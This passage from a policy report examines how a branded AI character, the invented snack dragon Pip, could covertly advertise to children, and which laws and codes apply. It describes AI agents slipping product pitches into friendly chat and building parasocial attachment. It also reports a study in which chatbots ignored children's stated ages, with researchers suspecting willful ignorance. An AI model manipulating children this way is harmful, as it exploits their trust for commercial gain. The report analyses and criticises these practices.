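Online, companies can often advertise without a commercial break. To illustrate blurred advertising, Kresses showed the 2022 workshop a mock-up of a brightly coloured game site with a branded sweets theme. It looked fun and easy to play, and nothing on it openly said that it was advertising. She asked whether a child would understand that it was, a stricter test than whether an adult could work it out. The FTC likewise judges claims about toys by how ordinary children would understand them.

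Kresses also warned against treating every brand that appears online as an advertisement. Another of her mock-ups showed a virtual world with a sign inviting players to "Grab your gear here". If the gear simulated real products, she said, this could well be advertising for them. If a brand ran the site, the whole world might be an advertisement. It might also be just a game, and the picture alone was not enough to tell.

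In 2023 the FTC published advice from its staff, and the agency's summary lists "Don't blur advertising" first. The staff advised companies to clearly separate advertising from children's entertainment and educational content, and to use formatting and visual and verbal cues to signal that an ad is coming. They also recommended explaining the commercial purpose when the product appears, agreeing on a common icon, teaching children about advertising, and having platforms offer tools and parental controls.

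According to a law firm's summary, Advertising Law Updates' *New FTC Staff Paper Addresses Dangers of Blurred Lines*, FTC staff thought disclosures were often inadequate and considered it best not to blur the line between advertising and other content for children at all. One worry was that children who come to trust certain online figures are less sceptical of advertisements from them. The FCC reasoned similarly about programme hosts in 1974.

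The paper is advice, and the FTC could not easily turn it into a rule. In the 1970s the FTC tried to ban all advertising to children below a certain age. Congress responded by taking away the agency's power to make rules on unfair advertising to children. Kresses said this restriction was still in place in 2022. The FTC can still act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices.

Advertising is harder to separate from other content in a conversation than on a page, where a designer can draw a border around the ad. The closest equivalent in Pip's app would be a separate screen for the snacks, which a child has to open on purpose and where Pip doesn't appear. The FTC's staff advised against the alternative of having Pip recommend snacks in the chat.

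### My Friend Cayla

This problem arose with a talking doll, My Friend Cayla, several years before toymakers had large language models. Genesis Toys made the doll for children aged 4 and up, and it connected to a phone app that recognised speech. It looked up answers to factual questions on websites such as Wikipedia, and otherwise used sentences its makers had written in advance.

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) reported that sentences spoken by the doll Cayla included many references to Disney films and Nickelodeon cartoons. Cayla would talk, for example, about how much she loved *The Little Mermaid*. ToyQuest, the company behind the app, had licensing agreements with both Disney and Nickelodeon. Fortune (2016) reported dozens of phrases about Disney's films and theme parks, as well as complaints from US advocacy groups that the doll covertly promoted Disney. European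 consumer groups called these references hidden marketing in BEUC's *Consumer organisations across the EU take action against flawed internet-connected toys*.

The evidence is a little weaker than those complaints suggest. A licensing agreement shows a business relationship, but none of these accounts shows that Disney paid for the lines or asked for them. In its detailed discussion, the Norwegian Consumer Council wrote only that such a line "can be a case of marketing within the toy". A scriptwriter trying to make a doll sound like a little girl might well have given her a favourite Disney film with no commercial motive.

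Payment should not be the only test of whether a character's talk is advertising. The Norwegian investigators also looked at Hello Barbie, a talking Mattel doll that chatted about its friends and pets, which were other Mattel products. Mattel did not need to pay anyone for these mentions, and neither does a snack company that operates its own dragon. The FCC's definition of commercial matter requires an advertiser to give the broadcaster something of value. That suits television, where the advertiser and the station are usually different companies, but with a branded agent they are often the same one.

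Cayla's lines were written in advance, which helped investigators because anyone with the script could list every mention of Disney. Pip's model generates a new sentence each time, so a classifier has to evaluate lines that nobody at the snack company has seen.

### Classifying a single line

The following procedure is a working tool rather than a legal test. It asks four questions about one thing that the agent said.

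1. **Who benefits if the child believes the line or acts on it?** If no company stands to gain, the line is not advertising. In practice the operator gains a little from almost anything pleasant its character says, so this question clears few lines. It is still useful for naming the beneficiary, which may be a partner company, as Disney would have been with Cayla.
2. **Who asked for the topic?** A child who asks about a product should get an answer, and a short, truthful one is information. The classifier should look back several turns, because an agent can plant the question. If Pip says that it has a secret in its treasure chest and a boy asks what it is, Pip raised the topic. Saying that you are hungry is not asking about a brand.
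3. **Would the agent have mentioned the product without the commercial instruction?** Someone with access to the system prompt can check by making Qiu and Mei's comparison, with the instruction and without it. If the product comes up much less often without it, the mention is advertising.
4. **Can this child tell where the selling starts?** The answer decides whether an advertisement is blurred. It does not turn an advertisement into ordinary talk. In BBB National Programs' *Can Kids Tell What’s an Ad*, the organisation that runs the Children's Advertising Review Unit calls for clearer distinctions whenever a child would reasonably take the advertisement for part of the show, game or story.

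The comparison in question 3 also helps estimate how likely it is that the instruction caused a particular line. Suppose Pip mentions the snacks in 60% of reruns with the instruction and in 3% without it. If the instruction never stops Pip from mentioning snacks it would have mentioned anyway, then it caused 57 out of every 60 mentions, or 95%. Nobody can prove that the instruction caused a particular mention, but a company would have a hard time arguing that it didn't.

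For a fair comparison, the classifier must remove every commercial influence, including product documents the app looks up and any saved note about a child's favourite flavour. If the classifier deletes one sentence from the prompt but leaves a snack catalogue in place, the baseline will look too high and the instruction's effect too small.

The table applies the four questions to five lines from Pip. Pip is invented, so the entries about what Pip would say without the instruction are assumptions.

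| Pip's line | Who benefits | Who raised the topic | Without the instruction | Can the child tell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't really breathe fire, but some beetles squirt boiling liquid!" | The child; the company only through general liking | The child, who asked about fire | Much the same | Nothing to spot | Not advertising |
| "The packet lists no nuts, but ask a grown-up to check." | The child; the company if she then eats the snack | The child, who asked about nuts | Much the same | She asked about the product herself | Information |
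| "Our snacks taste so good when you're worn out!" | The company | Pip; the girl only said she was tired | Hardly ever | No | Blurred advertising |
| "Now an advert. The company that made me wants you to buy its new chilli snack." | The company | Pip | Never | Probably from about 8, doubtful at 6 | Advertising, blurred for the youngest |
| "Is your dog better? Stay for one more riddle and tell me!" | Possibly the company | Pip, from saved memory | Unknown | No | Undecided |

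If Pip answered the question about nuts and added that the snacks were the crunchiest in the world, that claim would need to be classified separately because nothing in the child's question called for it. A classifier should generally split a reply wherever the character stops answering the question and starts recommending the product.

The announced advertisement is more honest than the remark about being worn out, but it is still host-selling in spirit, because the child hears it from a dragon she trusts during the dragon's own show. Even children who understand that it is meant to sell may want the snack more because Pip is selling it.

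How to classify the question about the dog depends on the prompt. If the prompt instructs Pip to bring up pets so that children grow fond of the brand, the question is blurred advertising without a product in it. If it instructs Pip only to keep sessions long, the motive is commercial, but the question is hard to call advertising because it promotes neither a product nor a brand. If it only instructs Pip to be kind, there is no commercial instruction. The classifier should leave the result open until somebody has read the prompt.

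### When the whole character is an advertisement

The beetle line passes because the procedure takes Pip as given and removes only the commercial instructions. A critic could also remove the snack company's purpose in creating Pip, which was to use a friendly dragon to make children like its brand. Without that purpose, Pip would not exist to talk about beetles. On this view, everything Pip says is advertising, so there is no point in sorting its lines.

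Kunkel's experiment offers some support. Of the 17 4- and 5-year-olds who watched a Smurfs cartoon followed by a Flintstones cereal commercial, eight (47%) chose the Smurfs' cereal afterwards and seven (41%) chose the Flintstones' cereal. The cartoon had apparently promoted cereal without mentioning any, though the group was small and the difference was only one child. In the group that watched the Flintstones cartoon with the Smurfs commercial, just 12% of the 4- and 5-year-olds picked the Flintstones' cereal. The Smurfs may simply have been more popular, or the name Smurfberry Crunch easier to connect with them.

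Kresses explained that, under American law, television stations may show programmes based on toys but may not run explicit advertisements for those toys in or next to them. If a station runs one, the FCC counts the entire programme as commercial time. By analogy, a snack company could operate Pip as a dragon who talks about beetles, but a single instruction to praise the snacks would make the whole conversation commercial. This approach reflects the fact that an hour of friendly talk can make a ten-second recommendation more persuasive, though an operator might find it harsh.

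The critic is right that a company running a mascot is advertising its brand, and the company should not describe the mascot as a neutral friend or tutor. The procedure is still needed for individual lines, because treating every sentence as equally commercial would leave a child or an auditor with no way to tell an answer about nuts from a plug for the snack. A permanent label on the chat has the same weakness, since it looks the same whether Pip is explaining beetles or promoting a product.

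A company may reply that it hides nothing by using a known mascot. Pip the dragon's face is on the packet and the company's name is on the app, so everyone knows that Pip represents the company. This is a fairly good reply for older users, such as a teenager who has chosen to chat with Fenty's Rose Amber.

It is much weaker for the children who use Pip, because a child can know that Pip belongs to the snack company without realizing that a particular remark about feeling tired is there to sell something. BBB National Programs points out that children may assume a popular character recommends a product just because the character likes it. The dragon's picture on the packet could even encourage that assumption by suggesting that Pip likes the snacks.

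Kunkel's older children also knew Fred Flintstone and the Smurfs well. In the host-selling group, 85% could identify the commercial when an interviewer pointed to it and asked, but only 42% left it out when they retold the story on their own. They knew Fred from a cartoon rather than a cereal box. Children might do better with a mascot they first met in a shop, but neither experiment tested one. The reply also doesn't address trust, the other half of the FCC's reasoning. A parasocial relationship, a child's lasting one-sided friendship with a character, may limit the effect of even a well-understood disclosure, and printing the character on the packet is one way to start that friendship.

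## The laws and codes that apply, and deciding whether the user is a child

If Pip's remark about being worn out counts as advertising, what the snack company has to do about it depends on where the child lives, how old she is and, under several laws, whether the company knows her age. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for something other than branded AI characters, such as advertisements, children's data, or chatbots that people treat as companions. This section describes the rules as of early December 2026.

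### Federal law in the United States

The broadest American rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers (or ordinary children, if the company is addressing them) about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

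If Pip told a boy that the snacks would make him run faster, the claim would be deceptive whether a copywriter or a model wrote it. Silence about the company's motive is harder to judge. The FTC could argue that a dragon misleads children by omission when it recommends snacks like a friend but has been instructed to sell them. The agency would have to argue this case by case, after children had already used the app.

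The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13 if the service is directed to children or the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a child. Pip's app is clearly directed to children, so the company can't avoid this requirement by saying it didn't know a user's age. Since April 2026, companies have also needed separate consent to share a child's data with third parties for purposes such as advertising.

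COPPA restricts what Pip can store about a child much more than what Pip can say. If a father agrees that the app may store his son's favourite flavour and use it for recommendations, COPPA doesn't stop Pip from recommending a packet of that flavour. COPPA doesn't protect children aged 13 or older.

The FTC has enforced COPPA against large platforms. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 settlement over the FTC's allegations that Google knew children were using YouTube and showed them targeted advertising without parental consent. In 2019 and again in 2024, the FTC also accused TikTok of knowingly keeping millions of children on its platform and collecting their data.

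In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders require these companies to supply information and create no new duty for anyone else. None went to a toymaker or a consumer brand, though the FTC could use what it learns in later cases.

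Kopp compares two Senate bills that would go further. The CHATBOT Act would ban the use of a child's or teenager's personal data for targeted advertising, except in marketing that responds to the user's most recent message. That exception could cover most of what Pip does, since the remark about tasty snacks responds to a girl who has just written that she is worn out. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would bar chatbots from advertising to minors altogether. Both bills were still proposals when Kopp reviewed them in June 2026, and they will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

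### State laws on chatbots and AI toys

The states have moved faster. By mid-2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, was tracking nearly 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to Kopp. They mostly concern self-harm, sexual content and emotional dependence, but some restrict chatbot behaviour that a company could also use to sell products.

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law defines these chatbots by what they can do. A chatbot qualifies if it gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations, even if it isn't marketed as a companion. Pip probably qualifies because it remembers birthdays and asks about the user's dog. The law exempts customer-service bots, which might include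 Fenty's Rose Amber, and video-game characters that talk only about the game.

When an operator knows that a user is under 18, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. None of these duties concerns advertising. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

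Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, when operators that admit minors will have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits.

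They will also have to switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. This could restrain Pip more than a label would, because without that memory Pip can't bring up a boy's favourite flavour a week later or ask how the dog is doing.

*SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill (the 25 June version), describes a duty to prevent chatbots from soliciting gifts or other spending from children and from "facilitating product advertisements during chats". That draft also banned using data about a child to target advertising.

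Legislators kept amending the bill after June. The draft, for example, would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, but according to the CalMatters (2026) summary of the final bill, the attorney general can obtain a report only on request and for cause. An operator should therefore check the enacted text, Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026, to see whether the ban on advertising in chats survived. If it did, Pip may not promote snacks to Californian children, even with disclosure.

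New York followed on 28 October 2026 with a law that bars companies from offering under-18s a chatbot that pretends to be human, builds emotional dependency, encourages self-harm or engages in sexually explicit conversation, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000.

Washington State's HB 2225 is more specific about emotional pressure. According to Kopp, it bans chatbots from using several techniques on minors, including prompts to come back for emotional support, excessive praise to foster attachment, and simulated distress when the user leaves. Pip would likely violate the law if it sulked when a child said goodnight, but might not if it cheerfully offered one more riddle.

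Two states have turned to bans on AI chatbot toys. California's September package included a four-year moratorium on such toys for children under 16, DanvilleSanRamon reported. *New York state bans AI chatbot toys for kids* (Dent, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on selling them in November. Under such a ban, a company could not sell a plush Pip in New York even if the toy told children the truth about its maker, but Pip's app could still hold the same conversations on a tablet.

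### The advertising industry's own code

The American guidance that fits a branded agent most closely comes from the advertising industry. The guidelines of the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) cover advertising to children under 13 in any medium, and in spring 2024 CARU warned that they also apply to AI. Policarpo's *Warning* explains that children must be able to identify advertising easily, and that advertisers should take special care not to make children believe that they are dealing with a real person or that they "have a personal relationship with a brand or brand character".

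Taken literally, the last point would rule out much of what makes Pip appealing. A girl whose dragon remembers her birthday will naturally think that they have a personal relationship. The snack company could reply that the warning concerns advertisements, and that Pip's birthday greeting isn't one. It could say this only because CARU's guidance, like most advertising rules, assumes that the advertisement is separate from the character.

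CARU then convened a working group of companies, which contributed to BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025). This risk matrix is a set of tables that pair each use of AI with its risks, safeguards, and questions for the company to ask itself. The safeguards include telling children clearly that they are communicating with an AI tool, disclosing advertising clearly, and disabling nudges and notifications. The risks include helping a child form a parasocial relationship with a chatbot, and *Generative AI & Kids* advises against designing chatbots to mimic human interaction.

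CARU's code is voluntary. CARU monitors advertising, asks companies to change whatever breaks the code, and can refer a company to the FTC if it refuses.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. "Ask your mum to get our new chilli snack!" would break this rule, but "Our snacks taste so good when you're worn out!" probably wouldn't, because it doesn't tell the child to do anything.

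That second line is more likely to breach another part of the directive. A company misleads consumers if it fails to identify a message's commercial intent when the context doesn't already reveal it and the omission is likely to affect a buying decision. If the practice is aimed at children, it is judged by its effect on an average child in that group. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring the company to disclose Pip's advertising, though the company has to work out how.

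The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The ban covers services that distribute users' content to the public, such as social networks, and exempts small companies. So it wouldn't apply to an app in which children talk only to Pip. The company may not need a profile anyway, since the child's last message is enough to prompt the snack line.

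Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. Kopp points out that the system must also materially distort behaviour and the harm must be significant. The act's recitals also preserve lawful commercial practices, including advertising. Persuading a child to buy one packet of snacks is unlikely to count as significant harm, but talking a lonely 12-year-old into spending hundreds of euros might well.

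Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the company that puts an AI system on the market to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The snack company would normally be responsible, because it releases Pip under its own name. It could comply by having Pip say that it is a computer program, without mentioning snacks. In studies of adults, however, such disclosures have done little to weaken persuasion.

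The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation, with particular attention to minors. Its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, which usually takes more than a year.

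The United Kingdom has kept the ban on directly urging children to buy, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its advertising code for non-broadcast media treats anyone under 16 as a child and covers marketing in a company's own online spaces. The code requires all marketing to be obviously identifiable as marketing.

The code's guidance on children under 12 is stricter when advertising is immersive or closely woven into other content. It calls for a prominent disclosure that interrupts the child and identifies the advertiser and its commercial intent. This is closer to an intent disclosure than anything in the American or EU rules above. If Pip's snacks count as high in fat, salt or sugar, the code also bars the company from advertising them in media aimed at under-16s, even with a disclosure.

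Britain's Children's Code is a data protection code for online services that under-18s are likely to use, including connected toys. Under the code, companies should put the child's best interests first, switch profiling off by default, and not nudge children into providing unnecessary data. Like COPPA, it could restrict the data Pip stores about a child, but it doesn't cover most of what Pip says.

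The table sets the main rules side by side. "Abstention" means that the company must refrain from doing something, whatever it discloses.

| Rule | Who is bound | Age limit | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | Nearly all businesses | None | Advertising disclosure where silence would deceive; abstention from deceptive and unfair practices | FTC |
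| COPPA (US) | Services directed to children, or that know a user is a child | Under 13 | None of the three; parental consent for data | FTC, state attorneys general |
| SB 243 (California, in force) | Operators of companion chatbots | Mainly under 18 | Identity disclosure | Injured users, in court |
| SB 1119 (California, mostly from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots that admit minors | Under 18 | Memory off by default, audits; abstention from product advertising in chats in the June draft | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
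| Chatbot law (New York, signed October 2026) | Chatbot companies | Under 18 | Abstention from posing as human and building dependency | Attorney general |
| AI toy bans (California and New York, signed autumn 2026) | Companies selling AI chatbot toys | Under 16 in California; children's toys in New York | Abstention from selling the toy | State authorities |
| CARU guidelines (US) | Advertisers, voluntarily | Under 13 | Identity and advertising disclosure; abstention from suggesting a personal relationship | CARU, with referral to the FTC |
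| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Traders | "Children", with no age given | Advertising disclosure; abstention from directly urging children to buy | National consumer authorities and courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 28 (EU) | Online platforms, except small ones | Under 18 | Abstention from profiled advertising | National regulators; the Commission for the largest platforms |
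| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | No fixed age | Abstention from harmful exploitation of age | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Companies that put AI systems on the market | All ages | Identity disclosure | National authorities |
| Advertising code (UK) | Advertisers | Under 16 | Advertising disclosure; abstention from directly urging children to buy | Advertising Standards Authority |
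| Children's Code (UK) | Online services that minors are likely to use | Under 18 | None of the three; limits on profiling and nudging | The data protection regulator |

### Gaps, and what to do about them

Of the rules in this table, only the British guidance for under-12s clearly requires a company to explain what it wants the child to think or do. A company could therefore comply with most of them and still leave a child with little idea of what Pip is for.

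Teenagers get less protection than children. COPPA and CARU's guidelines cover only children under 13, and the child protections in the British advertising code cover only those under 16, but many older teenagers use the messaging services where branded agents now appear.

Advertising rules also apply only to the promotion of something, usually a product. If Pip never mentions a snack and only makes children fond of the brand, a regulator would struggle to identify an advertisement. New York's and Washington's rules on emotional dependence might cover an extreme case, but they probably don't cover an ordinary friendly chat that a company has designed to make children like its brand.

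The Center for Digital Democracy argues that existing law falls short mainly because it regulates the records companies keep about identifiable people. A chatbot can judge a child's mood, choose an approach and discard the judgement, leaving no record for her parents to inspect or delete. In August 2026 the group proposed four principles for new laws:

1. Companies should disclose what their systems are built to maximise, so that regulators and researchers can examine it.
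2. Legislators should ban advertising to children in AI environments, or at least targeted and personalised advertising. They should also ban optimising for how persuadable someone is, inferring emotions for commercial purposes, and feeding the results of advertising back into the system to improve it.
3. A company's duties should depend on what its system does to minors as a group, and not on what the company admits to knowing about any one of them.
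4. The burden should fall on companies. Their data should not flow between the chat and the advertising system, consent should not excuse them, and independent auditors should check their models for commercial influence.

For Pip, a full ban on advertising in the second principle would make by far the biggest difference. The snack line only requires the model to detect that the child wrote "worn out", so a law aimed at sophisticated emotional profiling could easily fail to cover such a simple instruction. The third principle is attractive but hard to apply, because someone has to measure the effect on minors, including slow effects such as growing to like a brand.

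The group also stated that none of the more than one hundred state AI laws focuses on AI-driven advertising. Newsom signed SB 1119 four weeks later. If the bill's final text kept the ban on product advertisements in chats, California has already adopted part of the second principle, at least for companion chatbots.

Industry bodies would leave more to codes and to companies' own judgement. BBB National Programs notes in the introduction to its matrix that the technology is evolving and that each situation is unique, which is a reason to prefer guidance that can be revised quickly. People who make children's products also know things about them that legislators don't. CARU's working group included members from Hasbro and Nickelodeon, as well as from gaming, food and streaming. A company can also ask CARU to review a campaign before launch, which helps a careful designer more than a lawsuit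 two years later.

Business groups also object to particular laws. A coalition led by CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, complained that SB 1119 was supposed to protect children but appeared to create duties towards adult users as well (CalChamber, 2026). The American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators can meet some of these objections, which concern drafting and cost, by amending the bill.

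The argument that self-regulation is faster than legislation has some merit. CARU warned advertisers about personal relationships with brand characters in 2024, more than a year before California passed its first chatbot law. AI companies have a weaker record. Kopp, who favours regulation, describes their self-regulation as consistently reactive. She cites Meta, which added parental controls after press reports that its internal policies had allowed sexual chats with minors, and Character.AI, which restricted open-ended chat for minors only after lawsuits. She also found that no platform had voluntarily limited the commercial use of emotional inference.

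Not all companies oppose legislation. OpenAI supported SB 1119 after dropping a ballot measure it had drafted with Common Sense Media. A voluntary code seems well suited to details such as what a good disclosure looks like in a chat, but it is a poor way to stop a company that makes money by ignoring it.

### How an operator settles a user's age

Most of these duties apply only to users below a certain age, so an operator needs a way to decide which users are below it. It can design the service for children and treat every user as a child, ask users their ages, or estimate them from other evidence.

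Designing for children is the simplest and most reliable method. The snack company made Pip for children aged 6 to 10, so it has no reason to sort its users by age. The occasional adult who chats with Pip will get explanations written for a 7-year-old, which does no harm. The company also avoids collecting birthdays, identity documents or pictures of faces.

Deciding whether a user is a child is harder when a character has a mixed audience. Companies usually ask for a date of birth or put a minimum age in the terms of service, but children can enter a false date or leave the terms unread. Neither method would be sufficient under California's proposed regulations on age checks, which Eichen and Leong expect to set the standard for chatbots used in a web browser. The regulations would allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic checks that confirm whether someone is a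 minor without revealing anything else.

Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, a phone's or tablet's operating system asks for the user's age during account setup, then sends each app one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats an app developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. This is simpler than asking in every app, but it still relies on the age someone enters. If a mother sets up the family tablet in her own name, every app on it may treat her 8-year-old as an adult.

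Age prediction estimates a user's age from what they do or write. An operator can combine it with a declared age, and it may identify a child who lied at sign-up but later asks for help with a spelling test. It also requires the operator to monitor what users write, which is in some tension with the aim of protecting children's privacy.

Large companies' promises not to advertise to minors depend on these methods. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT, for example, is only as reliable as its age prediction. According to Kopp, OpenAI acknowledges that its model will misclassify some users, and no outsider has audited the model. The promise wouldn't apply to a brand's character just because it runs on an OpenAI model.

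Meta has used people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertising across its apps since December 2025, and users can't opt out. Meta says it doesn't do this to users it knows to be under 18, and targets advertising to them only by age and location. The Center for Digital Democracy notes that this protection depends entirely on Meta correctly identifying minors. A 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old may not be protected at all.

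### Whether chatbots notice children

Figueira and colleagues tested whether chatbots can detect from a conversation that the user is a child, and whether they act on it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they ran 1,050 automated chats with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, without logging in. The companies' policies didn't allow children under 13 to use any of these chatbots, except Gemini with a parent's consent.

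The researchers wrote messages from imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, and from imaginary teenagers and adults. Some of the children's messages stated an age, a birthday or a school year, such as "i am 9 years old". Others only hinted at the child's age through homework questions, television shows or video games, with spelling to suit that age. After each message the researchers asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. At the end they asked for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot would still reply.

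| What the "child" had written | Times the chatbot put the user under 13 |
|---|---|
| One message stating age, birthday or school year | 280 of 300 (93%) |
| One message with a hint | 67 of 360 (19%) |
| Six hints in the same chat | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Statements of age after those six hints | 298 of 300 (99%) |

After all six hints, the chatbots recognised the youngest imaginary child, a 5-year-old, in 10 of 15 chats, but the 11-year-old in only one. An 11-year-old asking for facts about cells for a science project sounds a lot like a 13-year-old doing the same.

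No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 chats with imaginary children. In two chats, the chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but not to get permission to use the service. The companies clearly failed to follow their own policies, at least for users who aren't logged in. These results don't show how well the companies' separate age-prediction systems work for people with accounts.

The researchers suspect "willful ignorance", partly because the chatbots were less likely to guess an age when the user seemed young. They also found that some chatbots used childish language while denying that the user was a child, but a model can copy a child's spelling and emojis without having worked out her age. Their most striking example looks more like bad arithmetic. When told that a user was born in July 2020, ChatGPT answered that she was 5, then said that she was 16 because it was 2026.

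The legal consequences are the same whether or not the chatbots were evasive. FTC guidance states that a service may have actual knowledge "where a child announces her age under certain circumstances". Figueira and colleagues argue that telling a chatbot should count, and they want regulators to clarify the point. Until regulators do, an operator such as Fenty would be unwise to assume that it doesn't know what a child has typed to its agent.

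Acting on the information isn't technically difficult. The researchers gave Gemini 3 a system prompt that told it to keep estimating the user's age and, once confident that the user was under 13, to suggest talking to a parent and end the chat. In separate tests, it did so in 59 of 60 chats where the child stated her age. When there was only a single hint of the child's age, it ended 6 of 72 chats, all with the imaginary 5-year-old. In the longer chats, it ended the conversation with every imaginary child before the fourth age check. An operator could instead use the estimate to switch off its commercial instructions and let the child keep talking.

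### What a miss rate means

A small percentage of children can still be a large number. Suppose 100,000 children under 13 use a general assistant that is meant to show advertising only to adults. If it recognised children as often as the chatbots did after six hints, it would identify about 42,000 and miss 58,000. If every child stated their age and the assistant matched the result in the last row of the table, it would still miss about 700.

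These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the 42% comes from 60 chats in which adults wrote the children's lines. A system that could see months of a user's activity might do better.

Much depends on how the operator treats users whose age is unclear. Figueira and colleagues counted both wrong guesses and refusals to guess as misses. In this hypothetical example, half of the 58,000 missed children were unclear cases, and the assistant took the other half for teenagers or adults. It showed advertising to both groups. It also has 100,000 adult users, of whom 10% are unclear cases, and it mistakes none of the rest for children.

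| How the operator treats unclear cases | Children shown advertising | Adults shown no advertising |
|---|---|---|
| As adults | 58,000 | 0 |
| As children | 29,000 | 10,000 |

Treating unclear cases as children keeps advertising from 29,000 children, but also from 10,000 adults. If the service had a million adults, the same number of children would be spared, but 100,000 adults would see no advertising, or between three and four adults for each child. Even that seems worthwhile, since most adults won't mind missing some advertisements and the main cost is the company's lost revenue. The balance would change if the operator locked unclear users out or made them show identification, because adults would then lose access or privacy.

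Laws differ on how operators must treat a user whose age is unclear. For services with a general audience, COPPA's test of actual knowledge lets an operator treat such a user as an adult, and gives the operator a reason not to find out more. Many state chatbot laws likewise protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, their age. From July 2027, SB 1119 will instead require operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Britain's Children's Code offers a similar choice.

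Neither way of handling unclear cases helps the 29,000 children whom the assistant confidently misclassifies as older. They benefit only from protections that everyone gets. An operator with a mixed audience should therefore write even the disclosures it intends for adults so that a child can follow them.

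## Wording and timing a disclosure that children can use

If the snack company decides to let Pip promote its snacks and to tell every child when this happens, it still has to choose what the disclosure will say, how to word it, whether to speak or write it, when to give it and how often. Researchers have tested all of these choices with children, but mostly in sponsored videos and television programmes, which children watch without taking part in a conversation.

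### What to say

The most detailed experiment tested a notice about payment. In *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children*, Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2020) showed 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 a short video in which the YouTuber Enzo Knol cooks fish fingers with his girlfriend, names the brand three times and repeatedly says the fish fingers are healthy. For one randomly chosen group, the video began with ten seconds of white text on a black screen explaining that Knol "is being paid by (brand) to advertise in his vlog". A child learns more from this notice than from a sponsorship label, but does not learn what the brand wants her to think or do.

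Of the children shown the notice, 79.3% remembered seeing some white text and 48.3% correctly recalled what it said, though any answer that mentioned advertising, promotion or the brand counted as correct.

| Measure | No notice | Notice, not recalled | Notice, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised advertising (1 to 6) | 3.55 | 4.08 | 5.13 |
| Understood selling intent (1 to 6) | 2.66 | 2.94 | 3.92 |
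| Understood persuasive intent (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| Remembered the brand | 55.8% | 66.7% | 92.9% |
| Liking for the brand (1 to 6) | 4.45 | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Wanted the fish fingers for dinner (1 to 6) | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.39 |

The last column overstates the notice's effect because it includes only children who remembered the notice. They may have been better readers, or already more alert to advertising, and might have scored higher anyway. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the notice, so it is fairer to count everyone who saw it. Averaging the last two columns, weighted by group size, gives about 4.59 for recognising advertising, which is 1 point higher than without a notice, rather than 1.6. Boerman and van Reijmersdal also compared the groups as randomised and found the same pattern with smaller effects.

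The paper's method section lists 54 children with the notice and 58 without, but its results give 58 with it. The percentages fit 58 with the notice and 54 without, so the method section probably has the two numbers reversed.

The notice had no significant total effect on how much children liked the brand or wanted the fish fingers, but it did have an indirect effect on wanting them. Children who recalled the notice scored 1.24 points higher on understanding selling intent, and each of those points was associated with 0.56 points less desire, giving an indirect drop of 0.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.47). Understanding persuasive intent seemed to raise desire by 0.51 points, though that could be chance. Overall, desire fell by 0.27 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Understanding wasn't randomised, so the indirect effect is a correlation, even though it comes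 from an experiment.

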